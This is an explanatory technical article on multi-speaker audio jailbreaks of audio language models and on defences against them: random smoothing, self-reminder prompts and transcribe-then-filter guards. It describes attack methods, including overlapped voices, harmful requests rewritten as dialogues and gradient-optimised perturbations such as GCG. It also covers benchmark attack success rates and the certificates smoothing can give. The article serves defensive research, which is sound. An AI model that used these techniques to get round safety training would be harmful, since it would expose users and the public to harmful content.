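# Defences against multi-speaker audio jailbreaks: random smoothing, self-reminder prompts and transcribe-then-filter guards

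## How several voices in one recording can defeat a model's safety training

An audio language model is a language model that takes sound as input without first turning it into text. A user can talk to it, or give it a recording and type a question about the recording. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini models work this way, as do open models such as Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio, which anyone can download and run. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, much as they train text chatbots. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give a harmful answer despite this training.

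A multi-speaker audio jailbreak is a recording with two or more voices that leads a model to give or approve of harmful content it should refuse. In overlapped speech, two people speak at the same time. In a dialogue attack, they take turns in a conversation that contains harmful content, and the attacker adds a typed question that is harmless by itself but refers to the conversation.

Three kinds of defence can be added to an existing model without retraining it. Random smoothing runs the model on several randomly noised copies of the recording and takes the majority outcome. A self-reminder is an instruction to answer responsibly, placed around the request or in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). Transcribe-then-filter converts the speech to text, which a separate classifier, called a guard model, then blocks or allows. Most published tests of these defences used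 recordings of one speaker, and there are good reasons to doubt that the results apply to recordings of two.

### From sound to answer

Sound reaches the system as a waveform, a list of air-pressure readings. Software usually converts it into a spectrogram, which shows how much energy each band of pitch carries over time. A neural network called the audio encoder compresses the spectrogram into a sequence of vectors, and a small adapter converts these into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the sound vectors and the typed words as one sequence and writes its answer. No step produces a transcript of the recording that anyone could inspect.

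In a pipeline, a speech recogniser (software that turns speech into text) transcribes the recording, and an ordinary text model answers from the transcript. The text model never receives the sound, so it misses whatever the recogniser drops, which can be a lot when there are two voices. A filter that reads the transcript can't judge those missing words either. *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs* (Zhan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared a pipeline with models that work directly from the sound, using multiple-choice questions about recordings with a main speaker and a bystander. The pipeline, which separates out the main voice, transcribes it and passes the text to GPT-4o, answered 96.7% of the questions about the main speaker correctly but only 50.7% of those about the bystander. Gemini 2.5 Pro, working from the sound, scored 97.3% and 65.5%. Part of the pipeline's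 loss is by design, since its first step favours one speaker, and one of the audio language models, Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, did slightly worse than the pipeline on the bystander (48.2%).

The three defences act at different points in this chain. Random smoothing changes the waveform before it reaches the encoder. A self-reminder changes only the typed part of the sequence. Transcribe-then-filter runs a speech recogniser alongside the audio language model, and a text guard model examines the resulting transcript. The audio language model itself works without a transcript.

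### Two voices at once, two voices in turn

Much of the earlier research on audio jailbreaks dealt with small optimised perturbations of a single voice. The attacker uses the model's gradients (calculations of how the output shifts when the input changes) to find a faint signal that makes the model comply when added to a recording of one person. A human listener may not notice it. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) class such perturbations as attacks on the signal. They class multi-speaker dialogue as an attack on meaning, along with role play and fiction.

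Random noise has some chance of working as a defence against an optimised perturbation, because the perturbation depends on fine numerical detail. But adding noise to a conversation that people can still follow doesn't change what the speakers say.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard*, built the test set on which most of the multi-speaker evidence rests. They call it SACRED-Bench and published it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, together with a guard model that listens to the audio itself. Zhan and colleagues describe it as the first multi-speaker jailbreak benchmark. Its attacker has no access to the model's parameters, optimises nothing and does not need repeated attempts. The harmful texts come from three existing collections, and a speech synthesiser voices them, while some of the harmless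 speech comes from a corpus of recordings of real speakers. It holds 400 recordings with overlapped speech and 1,364 dialogues, plus 717 recordings that mix speech with harmful sounds other than speech, which are not multi-speaker attacks. (A caption in the paper swaps the last two counts, but the overall averages for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o come out only with 1,364 dialogues.)

The recordings with overlapped speech combine a harmful utterance with a harmless one. The typed prompt is a yes-or-no question about the recording, such as whether it is suitable for a five-year-old. Every recording in this part is harmful, so Yang and colleagues count the attack as successful whenever the model approves of the recording or finds nothing wrong with it. The model does not have to produce anything dangerous, so a success is closer to a missed detection than to the usual jailbreak, in which a chatbot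 provides harmful instructions.

To make the dialogues, a language model rewrites a harmful request as a conversation between two people, and an open-ended typed question refers back to that conversation. In one example, the speakers discuss faking reviews for an online shop, and the user asks how to improve the ratings "as mentioned in the conversation". A filter that checks only the typed question receives an ordinary business query.

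Yang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort each open answer into harmful, direct refusal or wrong understanding. They counted every answer except a direct refusal as a successful attack, which somewhat inflates the success rates. Dialogue attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 63.93% success rate, of which 55.12 percentage points were harmful answers and 8.81 were answers that misunderstood the question. In this test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was also judging its own answers. Its judgements matched those of human annotators 91% of the time on a sample of 50 dialogues, which is reassuring, though the sample is small.

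### What undefended models did

The table gives the attack success rates, in per cent, that Yang and colleagues measured with no added defence. This rate is the share of attack inputs that get a harmful answer, as decided by a stated judge. For the overlapped speech, the approval counts as the harmful answer. The last column shows how often the model wrongly called a recording harmful in a control set of 400 harmless recordings.

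| Model | Overlapped speech, yes-or-no question | Dialogue attack, open question | Harmless recordings called harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 100.00 | 96.48 | 1.25 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 99.78 | 87.02 | 1.25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83.50 | 78.58 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 73.00 | 53.67 | 0.75 |
| Kimi-Audio | 69.00 | 61.36 | 4.75 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 49.25 | 84.82 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.25 | 63.93 | 1.00 |

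With 400 recordings, chance can move a figure in the overlapped-speech column by up to about five points either way, so the gap between GPT-4o and Kimi-Audio there means little. The larger gaps are real, but the models rank differently in the two columns. GPT-4o did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the dialogues and far worse on the overlapped speech. Qwen3-Omni missed about half of the overlapped recordings and failed on most of the dialogues. A defence that fixes one of these problems may have no effect on the other.

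Qwen2-Audio labelled every harmful recording with overlapped speech as acceptable, but it did the same for nearly every harmless one, so it scored almost the same as a program that accepts everything. The 100% in the top row is therefore evidence that the model cannot do the task at all, and only weak evidence that the second voice caused the failure.

All these models are old by the standards of October 2026, and there are few results on newer ones. *AEGIS* (Liao, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on SACRED-Bench's dialogues. Without a defence, Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model from 2026, gave unsafe answers 17.2% of the time, compared with 26.4% for Voxtral Small, 46.4% for Phi-4 and 0.4% for Ultravox v0.5. These figures can't be compared with those in the table to show that models have improved, because the two studies got very different results for the same model. Qwen2-Audio's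 rate in *AEGIS* was 42.45%, less than half the earlier figure, probably in part because the judge, the guard model Llama Guard 3, labels answers only as safe or unsafe and has no category for misunderstandings. For the same reason, Ultravox's 0.4% could reflect good safety training or a failure to follow the conversations.

For overlapped speech there is a newer test with a more demanding idea of failure. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VoxSafeBench*, placed an unsafe spoken request beneath a harmless one and checked whether the model answered the unsafe request. They used 552 items, in English and Chinese:

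| Model | Unsafe answers, English (%) | Unsafe answers, Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 8.7 | 9.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 4.7 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 6.5 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 6.2 | 14.5 |

These rates are far below the ones in SACRED-Bench, and most of the drop must come from the task. Even GPT-4o, an older model, scores only 6.5% here in its audio version, whereas Yang and colleagues reported 73.00% for GPT-4o. Failing to object to a recording is much easier than volunteering an answer to the unsafe half of it. Wang and colleagues also began every item with an instruction to consider the speaker, the delivery and the background before answering. The instruction gives no advice about refusing, but it means the models were not tested quite as they are normally used.

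The rates are low, but the overlap itself seems to cause a good part of them. For each unsafe answer, Wang and colleagues gave the model the hidden request on its own. Gemini-3-Pro then handled the request safely in 62.0% of cases, and every model did so in at least 46.8%. Each model gave only 27 to 77 unsafe answers, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. Neither this study nor the one by Liao and colleagues includes the leading commercial models of 2026.

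### Detecting the harm and answering anyway

The models can mostly make out the words in SACRED-Bench's recordings, so mishearing is not the main explanation for their failures. Two listeners each heard 25 of the recordings with overlapped speech and picked out the harmful content in 100% and 96% of them, though one listener was an author. When Yang and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to describe the recordings, it either reported both voices or declined to repeat one of them on safety grounds in 93% of cases, yet it approved of 37.25% of the recordings.

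Liao and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the models' internal activations at each layer to distinguish harmful recordings that had produced unsafe answers from harmless recordings that had produced safe ones. The classifier could separate the two in the middle and later layers, where the probability of words that begin a refusal stayed close to zero. They conclude that the network contains information about the risk but that this information does not lead to a refusal. I would treat this conclusion with a little caution. The harmless clips used to train their defence were single spoken prompts, and if the clips in this experiment were similar, the classifier may partly have learned to tell a conversation from a lone voice. The harmful recordings also mix SACRED-Bench dialogues with single-speaker attacks.

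Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with a different method. In one of their tasks, an adult makes a request that is appropriate only for adults while a child is audible in the background. Qwen3-Omni answered correctly 91.5% of the time when asked directly whether a child was present, but took the child into account in only 0.5% of its responses to the adult. Gemini-3-Pro detected the child 84.5% of the time and took the child into account in 42.5% of its responses, which rose to 75.0% when the researchers stated the child's presence in text. These cases are not jailbreaks, but they suggest that safety training that works on text is less effective when the same facts are conveyed by sound.

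The dialogue attack adds a further twist, because the harmful matter and the question arrive by different routes. Yang and colleagues tried to isolate the effect on Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| What the model received | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Harmful instruction as text only | 57.96 |
| Harmful speech only | 65.03 |
| Harmful dialogue plus harmless typed question | 78.58 |

The combination helps the attacker by about 14 points over speech alone. Yang and colleagues read the 78.58% as proof that it defeats safeguards built for a single kind of input, but Gemini 1.5 Pro already failed on well over half of the plain typed instructions, so much of that figure needs no special construction. The comparison also changes several things at once. In the example about fake reviews, the second speaker has already supplied the method, and the model only has to repeat it. No version has one voice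 read the whole script, so the experiment cannot show how much the second speaker contributes.

Confusion accounts for some of the remaining attacks counted as successful. Recent systems still struggle to follow several speakers. On *MSI-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-speaker ability rather than safety, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 66.8%, and GPT Realtime 2.1 scored 58.3%. A model that loses track of who said what may give a useless answer, which a strict judge counts as a successful attack.

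### Why attack success alone is a poor score

Feng and colleagues write the attack success rate as an average over *n* attack inputs:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E(\tilde{x}_i, o_i)$$

Here $\tilde{x}_i$ is an attack input, $o_i$ is the system's answer to it, and $E$ is the judge's verdict, 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the system refuses, and it has the same form. Over *m* harmless requests $x_j$, with $R$ equal to 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise:

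$$\text{over-refusal} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} R(x_j, o_j)$$

An invented example shows why a defence should be judged on both attack success and over-refusal. An undefended model is tested on 100 attack recordings and 100 harmless ones. 60 of the attacks succeed, and the model refuses 5 of the harmless requests. Defence A refuses everything, so its attack success rate is 0% and its over-refusal rate is 100%. Defence B lets 15 attacks through and refuses 12 harmless requests. Judged on attack success alone, A is better than B, even though A makes the model unusable.

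Even B may have a larger downside than it seems to. If one recording in a hundred is an attack, then among 10,000 recordings B stops 45 attacks that would have succeeded and turns away 693 more harmless users than the undefended model does.

Abstentions can make a defence look better than it is if an evaluator counts them as blocked attacks but leaves them out of over-refusal. A defence abstains when it declines to answer because it cannot decide, for example when its votes are split, and refuses when it has judged a request harmful. The user gets no answer in either case. Zhan and colleagues came across an example when they told models to answer questions about the main speaker and to choose "I don't know" for questions about the bystander. Llama-Omni 2 responded correctly to 87.0% of the bystander questions, the best result of any model without special training. But it had mostly stopped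 answering, so its accuracy on questions about the main speaker fell to 32.9%, from 95.7% without the instruction.

Any increase in over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, has to be measured against the undefended model's rate, which is rarely zero. Feng and colleagues found that, across ten open models, undefended systems refused 17.1% of harmless spoken requests. Liao and colleagues tested undefended models on a spoken version of XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound alarming, and found refusal rates from 3.2% for Voxtral Small to 36.8% for Qwen2-Audio. Both studies used one speaker per request.

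SACRED-Bench's harmless control set does not measure how often models refuse harmless requests. Yang and colleagues take its low error rates as a sign that no model over-refuses, but the models were only asked to judge whether each recording was harmful. A model can do that accurately and still refuse harmless requests. Qwen2-Audio wrongly flagged 1.25% of the control recordings but refused 36.8% of the XSTest prompts. The 400 control recordings also match only the yes-or-no tasks, so the benchmark has no harmless conversations with harmless questions to compare with the 1,364 dialogues. A guard that blocked every open question about a conversation would cut the success rate of the dialogue attacks to 0% and raise no false alarms on the control set, but it would also block people asking for a summary of their own meetings.

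## How random smoothing works and what it can guarantee

Random smoothing runs a model on noisy copies of a recording and takes the majority result. The method comes from image recognition, where researchers call it randomized smoothing. They proved that a small enough change to an image cannot alter the majority result. The proof also holds for sound, but it only covers changes far smaller than adding a second voice.

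### The algorithm

A user sends a recording and a typed question. The system then works as follows:

1. It draws N noise signals, each as long as the recording. The noise is usually Gaussian, which means that every value in it is a random number from a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation σ.
2. It adds each noise signal to the waveform, which gives N noisy copies.
3. It runs the model on every copy, with the same typed question each time.
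4. A judge labels each answer as a refusal or as compliance. The judge can be a list of typical refusal phrases or another language model.
5. The system counts the labels and returns the majority outcome. If the vote is too close, it abstains.

Noise flooding, a cheaper relative, adds noise once and returns whatever the model answers, with no vote and no guarantee.

The labels matter because a language model rarely words an answer the same way twice, so a vote over raw answers would have no majority. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) solves this for models that take an image and a text prompt. It uses a judge to sort answers into harmful and harmless, so the vote is between two classes.

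Judges make mistakes, and Seferis and colleagues worked out how much this matters. If the judge mislabels a share ε of the answers, equally often in both directions, and gives the majority label to a share q, then the true share is

$$p = \frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With ε = 5% and q = 90%, p is 94.4%. Errors of this kind make the majority look smaller than it is, so a guarantee calculated from q is still valid. The condition fails if the judge misses harmful answers more often than it raises false alarms. This could easily happen with dialogue attacks, because a judge that reads only the answer may mistake a harmful answer for ordinary business advice.

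### What a vote of five does

Suppose the model refuses each noisy copy with probability *p*, independently of the others. For an odd number of copies N, the chance that the majority refuses is

$$\sum_{t=(N+1)/2}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\,p^{t}(1-p)^{N-t}$$

With five copies and *p* = 0.7, the chances of exactly three, four and five refusals add up to 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837. The table gives the results, in percentages, for other values of *p* and for a stricter rule under which the system abstains unless at least four of the five copies agree.

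| Chance of refusal per copy | Simple majority: refuses | Simple majority: answers | Four of five: refuses | Four of five: answers | Four of five: abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 84 | 16 | 53 | 3 | 44 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 19 | 19 | 62 |
| 30 | 16 | 84 | 3 | 53 | 44 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 99.1 | 0.05 | 92 | 8 |

Voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely, so the defence works only if the noise raises the chance of refusal above one half. If the model still answers 90% of noisy copies of an attack, voting raises the attacker's chance of success from 90% to 99.1%.

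In the first row, the stricter rule lets through only 3% of the attempts, compared with 16% under a simple majority, mostly because it abstains more. It will abstain just as often on a harmless request about which the model is equally undecided. A simple majority can reduce over-refusal. If the model refuses 10% of the noisy copies of a harmless request, a simple majority refuses the request 0.9% of the time. Under the four-of-five rule, the user gets no answer about 8% of the time, nearly always because the system abstains.

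Five copies are also too few for statistical confidence. A model equally likely to refuse or comply would produce a unanimous vote one time in 16, or 6.25%. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), an audit of jailbreak defences for text models, points out that a vote needs at least six unanimous copies to be significant at the 5% level. An error limit of 0.1% requires at least 11.

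Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, use a significance test of this kind to decide when to abstain. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their system abstained on 12% of the images when it used 100 copies of each, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. They also note that an attacker can force the system to abstain by designing a change that splits the votes almost evenly. Such an attack doesn't produce a harmful answer, but it can make the service useless for whoever has to process the recording.

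### The same idea in text

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapted smoothing to text chatbots. The method makes N copies of the prompt, randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each, and collects the chatbot's answers. A judge labels each answer as a jailbreak or not, and the system returns a randomly chosen answer from the larger group.

The method exploits a weakness in attacks such as GCG, which uses the model's gradients to find a string of odd characters that makes the model comply when added after a harmful request. A few typos stop the string from working. GCG succeeded 98.0% of the time against Vicuna, an early open chatbot, and 52.0% against Llama 2. With two copies of the prompt and 10% of the characters replaced at random, the rates fell to 13.9% and 3.1%, and with more than six copies both fell below 1%. The typos also hurt ordinary use. With 20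 copies and 5% of the characters replaced, Vicuna's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning dropped from 77.4% to 71.9%.

SmoothLLM also has a guarantee, but it assumes that the attack string fails whenever at least *k* of its characters change. Robey and colleagues calculate the chance that one copy escapes the jailbreak from *k*, the length of the prompt and the percentage of characters changed, then put that chance into the voting formula above. Fluent attacks contain no such fragile string. SmoothLLM only halved the success of PAIR, in which a language model writes persuasive prompts in normal prose, against Vicuna and GPT-4. Pratap and colleagues tested 100 jailbreak prompts that rely on role play, invented personas and similar framings, and in one of their case studies the character noise made the attacks succeed more often than with no defence.

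Later versions try to alter the prompt while keeping it readable. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces the typos with rewrites that keep the meaning, such as paraphrases and summaries, and votes over the model's answers to them. DR-Smoothing, which Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, combines both approaches. It damages each copy with random changes to characters or words, then repairs it with a spelling check, translation, paraphrase or similar rewrite before passing it to the model. A judge labels the answers and the majority decides. If most answers comply, the system answers the original request rather than a repaired copy.

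The guarantee of DR-Smoothing concerns the vote. To make the majority refuse with probability at least 1 − ε, Lin and colleagues require the chance of refusal per copy to satisfy

$$p \ge \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}}$$

For 95% certainty (ε = 0.05), the bound requires *p* to be at least 0.62 with 100 copies and 0.89 with 10. With five copies it requires *p* to be above 1, which is impossible. The bound is very loose for small votes, although Lin and colleagues call it tight. By the exact formula, five copies already reach 95% when *p* is about 0.81. Under either formula, somebody has to show that *p* is high. Lin and colleagues assume that it rises at least in proportion to the amount of damage, but whether this holds for a given attack has to be tested.

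Neither method carries over Cohen and colleagues' guarantee, because a prompt is a sequence of separate symbols and a small Gaussian number has no natural way of being added to a word. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, avoid this problem by hiding a random selection of the user's words in each copy and counting how many words an attacker can change before the majority could flip. The original theorem applies directly to sound, because a waveform is a list of numbers, like an image.

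### The guarantee for Gaussian noise

Cohen and colleagues prove that the majority outcome cannot change as long as the attacker's change to the input is smaller than the radius

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

- σ is the standard deviation of the noise.
- p_A is the probability of the likeliest outcome on a noisy copy, for example a refusal.
- p_B is the probability of the runner-up. With only two outcomes, p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula shortens to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).
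- Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. Half of the curve lies below 0, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, and 99% of it lies below 2.33, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33.
- R is a distance. To compare an attack with it, take the difference between the altered and the original waveform at every sample, square these differences, add them up and take the square root. This number is called the norm of the change.

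The theorem is easier to understand if the noisy copies are pictured as a cloud of points around the original recording. The model refuses most of these points and complies with a few. When an attacker alters the recording, the whole cloud moves. If the move is small, the new cloud still overlaps most of the old one, so most of the votes can't change.

The exact radius, R, comes from the worst case for the defender, in which all the points the model complies with lie beyond a flat boundary in the direction of the attacker's move. If the model refuses 99% of the cloud, the boundary is 2.33σ from the centre. Moving the cloud a distance *d* towards the boundary lowers the chance of refusal to Φ(2.33 − *d*/σ), where Φ is the share of the bell curve below a given position. This chance stays above one half until *d* reaches 2.33σ, so R is 2.33σ.

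The proof doesn't depend on how the model works, so it holds for a neural network of any size. Cohen and colleagues also show that nobody can prove a larger radius from the two probabilities alone. A particular model may withstand bigger changes, but proving that would require more information about it.

The theorem guarantees a stable outcome, which is useful only if that outcome is safe. If a model complies with 99% of the noisy copies of an attack, the same theorem guarantees that it will keep complying when the recording changes slightly. Seferis and colleagues found a milder form of this problem with LLaVA 1.6, an open model for images and text. For one harmful prompt, it gave mostly harmful answers under noise, so they could not certify a safe majority.

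The model also has to work on noisy input. Cohen and colleagues trained their image classifiers on noisy pictures, but accuracy still fell, to 67% at σ = 0.25 and 44% at σ = 1. Someone who adds random smoothing to a finished audio language model skips this training and has to choose a σ at which the model already works.

### The price of a certificate

In practice nobody knows p_A exactly. The system estimates it from a finite number of copies and has to use a cautious lower limit. Even if every copy produces the same outcome, the number of copies caps the radius. The table applies Cohen and colleagues' formula for this most favourable case, at 99.9% confidence:

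| Copies, all with the same outcome | Lower limit for p_A | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | none |
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |

A vote over five copies therefore certifies nothing at this confidence level, though it can still serve as a practical defence. Increasing the number of copies from 1,000 to 100,000 enlarges the radius by only about half.

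Using 100 copies may be practical. Seferis and colleagues found that on LLaVA 1.6, 100 copies gave about half the radius that 10,000 did. Because four data-centre graphics processors can handle copies in parallel, 100 copies took 2.8 seconds, compared with about 1.6 seconds for up to 50. Processing 1,000 copies took 38 seconds.

The certificate covers only changes to the image and assumes the text prompt stays fixed. An equivalent certificate for an audio language model would cover changes to the recording but not to the typed question, and a dialogue attack uses both.

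### Noise on the waveform, noise on the features

A radius is measured in the representation that received the noise, which for sound can be the waveform, the spectrogram or the audio encoder's vectors. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (Park, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) compared noise on the waveform with noise on log-mel features, a type of spectrogram with pitch bands spaced roughly as human hearing separates them. The experiments used small classifiers, not language models, on recordings of one speaker saying a single word and on five-second clips of environmental sounds.

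With σ = 0.02, the environmental-sound classifier was correct and had a certified radius above zero on 68.42% of clips when noise was added to the features, and on 65.53% when it was added to the waveform. This difference doesn't show that feature noise protects better. An attacker who plays a sound into the microphone changes the waveform, whereas a certificate for the features covers small changes to the spectrogram. Because the conversion from sound to spectrogram is non-linear and loses information, there is no simple way to translate that certificate into a range of permitted sounds.

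Audio software often clips a signal, limiting every value to between −1 and 1. When Park and colleagues clipped recordings after adding noise at σ = 0.0025, the share of certified spoken words fell from 92.25% to 80.05%. The certificate remains valid, but it applies to the classifier and the clipping step together. Their published signal levels imply that the recordings had an average level of about 1, so clipping must have removed some of the speech as well as some noise. It would remove much less from quieter recordings.

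In *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) add the noise later, to the vectors that the audio encoder produces. Their model listens and speaks at the same time, and their attacks are faint optimised perturbations of the user's channel, not extra speakers. The largest radius they could certify with 1,000 copies was 0.616, measured on the vectors. In the audio itself, this covers changes up to about 26 decibels below the level at which a listener could hear them over the speech, while the strongest attacks reached that level. They call the certificate "a guaranteed floor, not a guarantee against the strong attacks". The version they recommend for everyday use adds noise only during training and takes no vote, so the certificate doesn't apply to it.

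### A second voice compared with the certified radius

An example with invented numbers shows how far a waveform certificate is from covering overlapped speech. One person speaks for five seconds, recorded at 16,000 samples per second. The recording's root mean square (RMS) level, the usual measure of average signal strength, is 0.05 on a scale where the loudest possible value is 1. The defence adds noise with σ = 0.005, and the model refuses 99% of the noisy copies. The attacker adds a second voice, 10 decibels quieter than the first.

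| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of samples | 5 × 16,000 | 80,000 |
| Norm of the first voice | 0.05 × √80,000 | 14.1 |
| Norm of the second voice | (0.05 / √10) × √80,000 | 4.5 |
| Norm of the added noise | 0.005 × √80,000 | 1.4 |
| Certified radius R | 0.005 × 2.33 | 0.012 |

The second voice is about 385 times larger than the radius. If an attacker spread the largest certified change evenly over the recording, each sample would move by about 0.00004, little more than the smallest step in an ordinary 16-bit audio file. Even establishing the 99% in this example at 99.9% confidence takes 688 copies, and the model must refuse every one.

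The radius is also small in published results. With the same σ and clip length of five seconds, Park and colleagues report a median radius of 0.016, which is 85 decibels below the signal, compared with 62 decibels below the speech in the invented example. Most of the difference arises because their clips are much louder relative to the noise.

Adding enough noise to close the gap would drown out the speech. For R to reach 4.5, σ would have to be about 1.9, which is 38 times the level of the speech. Longer recordings widen the gap, because the norm of a voice grows with the square root of its duration while R stays the same. For one minute of sound, the norm of the second voice would be about 1,300 times R.

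Even without a certificate, random smoothing may stop an attack. Noise might drown out a quiet second voice, but whether that helps depends on the task. In the test by Wang and colleagues, a model that can't make out the hidden unsafe request can't answer it. In the yes-or-no test by Yang and colleagues, noise that hides the harmful voice could make the model approve more often.

### Harm that lies in the meaning

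The noise in the example is 20 decibels below the speech, too quiet to stop a listener from following what is said. Audio language models can tolerate much more. *AudioJudge* (2025) tested GPT-4o-Audio as a judge of spoken chatbot answers, adding white noise until the speech was only 1 decibel stronger than the noise. Depending on the original verdict, 73% to 93% of the model's judgements stayed the same. This suggests that a model can follow the content of speech through heavy noise, although the test used chatbot exchanges rather than audio of several people talking.

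This tolerance weakens the defence against dialogue attacks, which Liao and colleagues class as compositional jailbreaks. As long as the words stay intelligible, every noisy copy contains the same conversation, and the typed question about it has no noise. The model is therefore unlikely to refuse a noisy copy more often than the original. Voting makes the model's usual response to each dialogue more consistent, whether that is to answer or to refuse, so the average attack success rate could move slightly in either direction. Noise strong enough to make the words unintelligible would stop the attack, but it would also prevent the model from answering harmless questions about the same conversation.

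## What noise defences achieved on speech models

Most tests of noise defences on speech models have used attacks based on faint optimised perturbations. A little noise stops nearly all of these attacks if the attacker doesn't expect it. An attacker who plans for the noise can still succeed often, but needs a much louder perturbation. Every speech experiment described here used one speaker per recording or channel, so the attack success rates may not hold for overlapped speech or dialogue attacks.

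### Noise added once

In *SpeechGuard*, Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) tested four models they had built at Amazon by joining an audio encoder to Flan-T5 or Mistral 7B, two small open language models. Fifteen people read out 180 harmful questions, with one reader per recording. The attack used the models' gradients to compute a barely noticeable perturbation, about 60 decibels quieter than the speech. An attack counted as successful only if Claude 2.1 judged the answer both unsafe and relevant to the question.

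The defence adds white noise to the waveform. Peri and colleagues call it a simplified version of randomized smoothing, but the model runs only once, on one noisy copy, so the method is noise flooding. The table shows attack success rates in per cent. Noise levels are in decibels below the speech, and the noise gets louder from left to right.

| Model | No defence | 60 dB | 48 dB | 30 dB | 24 dB |
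|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 90.3 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Flan-T5, first trained to transcribe speech | 90.9 | 8.1 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Mistral, first trained to transcribe speech | 93.8 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| The same, with extra safety training on text | 93.9 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

At 60 decibels, the noise is about as faint as the perturbation, yet it stops more than 90% of the attacks that would have succeeded. The perturbation may contribute little to the remaining successes, since the four models also gave an unsafe answer in at least one of three tries for 0.3% to 7.3% of the recordings when plain noise was added to the original harmful questions.

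SpeechGPT, a public model, did worse with plain noise. It had answered 158 of the recordings safely without noise. With noise added at 30 decibels, it answered 20.3% of those unsafely in at least one of three tries, and with much fainter noise at 60 decibels, it did so for 22.2%. Almost any small change to the recording seems to break its refusals, so adding noise could make a model like this give harmful answers it would not otherwise have given.

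### The cost to ordinary use

Peri and colleagues also asked three of their models 100 harmless spoken questions. Noise at 30 decibels lowered the share of helpful answers from 42% to 30% for Flan-T5, from 79% to 71% for Mistral and from 81% to 69% for Mistral with extra safety training. They call the effect on usefulness minimal, but a loss of 8 to 12 points seems larger than that. They did not measure helpfulness at 24 decibels, the loudest setting in the attack test. The losses also don't measure over-refusal, because an answer can be unhelpful when the model mishears the question as well as when it refuses.

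Louder noise does far more damage. *SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) measured how well Qwen2-Audio transcribed recordings of single readers and how useful its answers were in a general test of audio chat. It compared white noise with a denoiser, which tries to remove noise from the recording, and with activation patching, which changes values inside the network.

| Defence | Word error rate, clear recordings (%) | Word error rate, harder recordings (%) | Chat score (1 to 10) |
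|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.64 | 5.25 | 6.77 |
| Denoiser | 3.40 | 6.80 | 6.28 |
| White noise, weakest setting | 7.25 | 21.30 | 5.96 |
| White noise, strongest setting | 27.88 | 58.10 | 5.25 |
| Patching 5% of the language model's neurons | 3.15 | 5.89 | 6.80 |

These noise settings are probably much louder than Amazon's. For speech with an RMS level of 0.05, as in the earlier example of a second voice, evenly distributed noise would be about 13 decibels quieter than the speech at the weakest setting and slightly louder at the strongest. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, because faint noise makes a model somewhat less helpful, while loud noise leaves it unable to follow speech.

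Djanibekov and colleagues tested a denoiser against recordings of 246 harmful questions, each spoken by one synthetic voice, with optimised perturbations added. The denoiser reduced the attack success rate against Qwen2-Audio from 79.5% to 0.8%, but raised the word error rate by nearly a third. A program decided which attacks had succeeded by searching the answers for typical phrases. It could count a meaningless answer as safe, so some of the improvement may come from useless answers rather than refusals.

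Activation patching is meant to undo the attack inside the network. The researchers first find the neurons whose values differ most between the original recording and the attacked one. They then run the model on the attacked recording, but replace those neurons' values with the ones from the original. A real system never receives the original, so it would have to use a denoised copy of the attacked recording instead.

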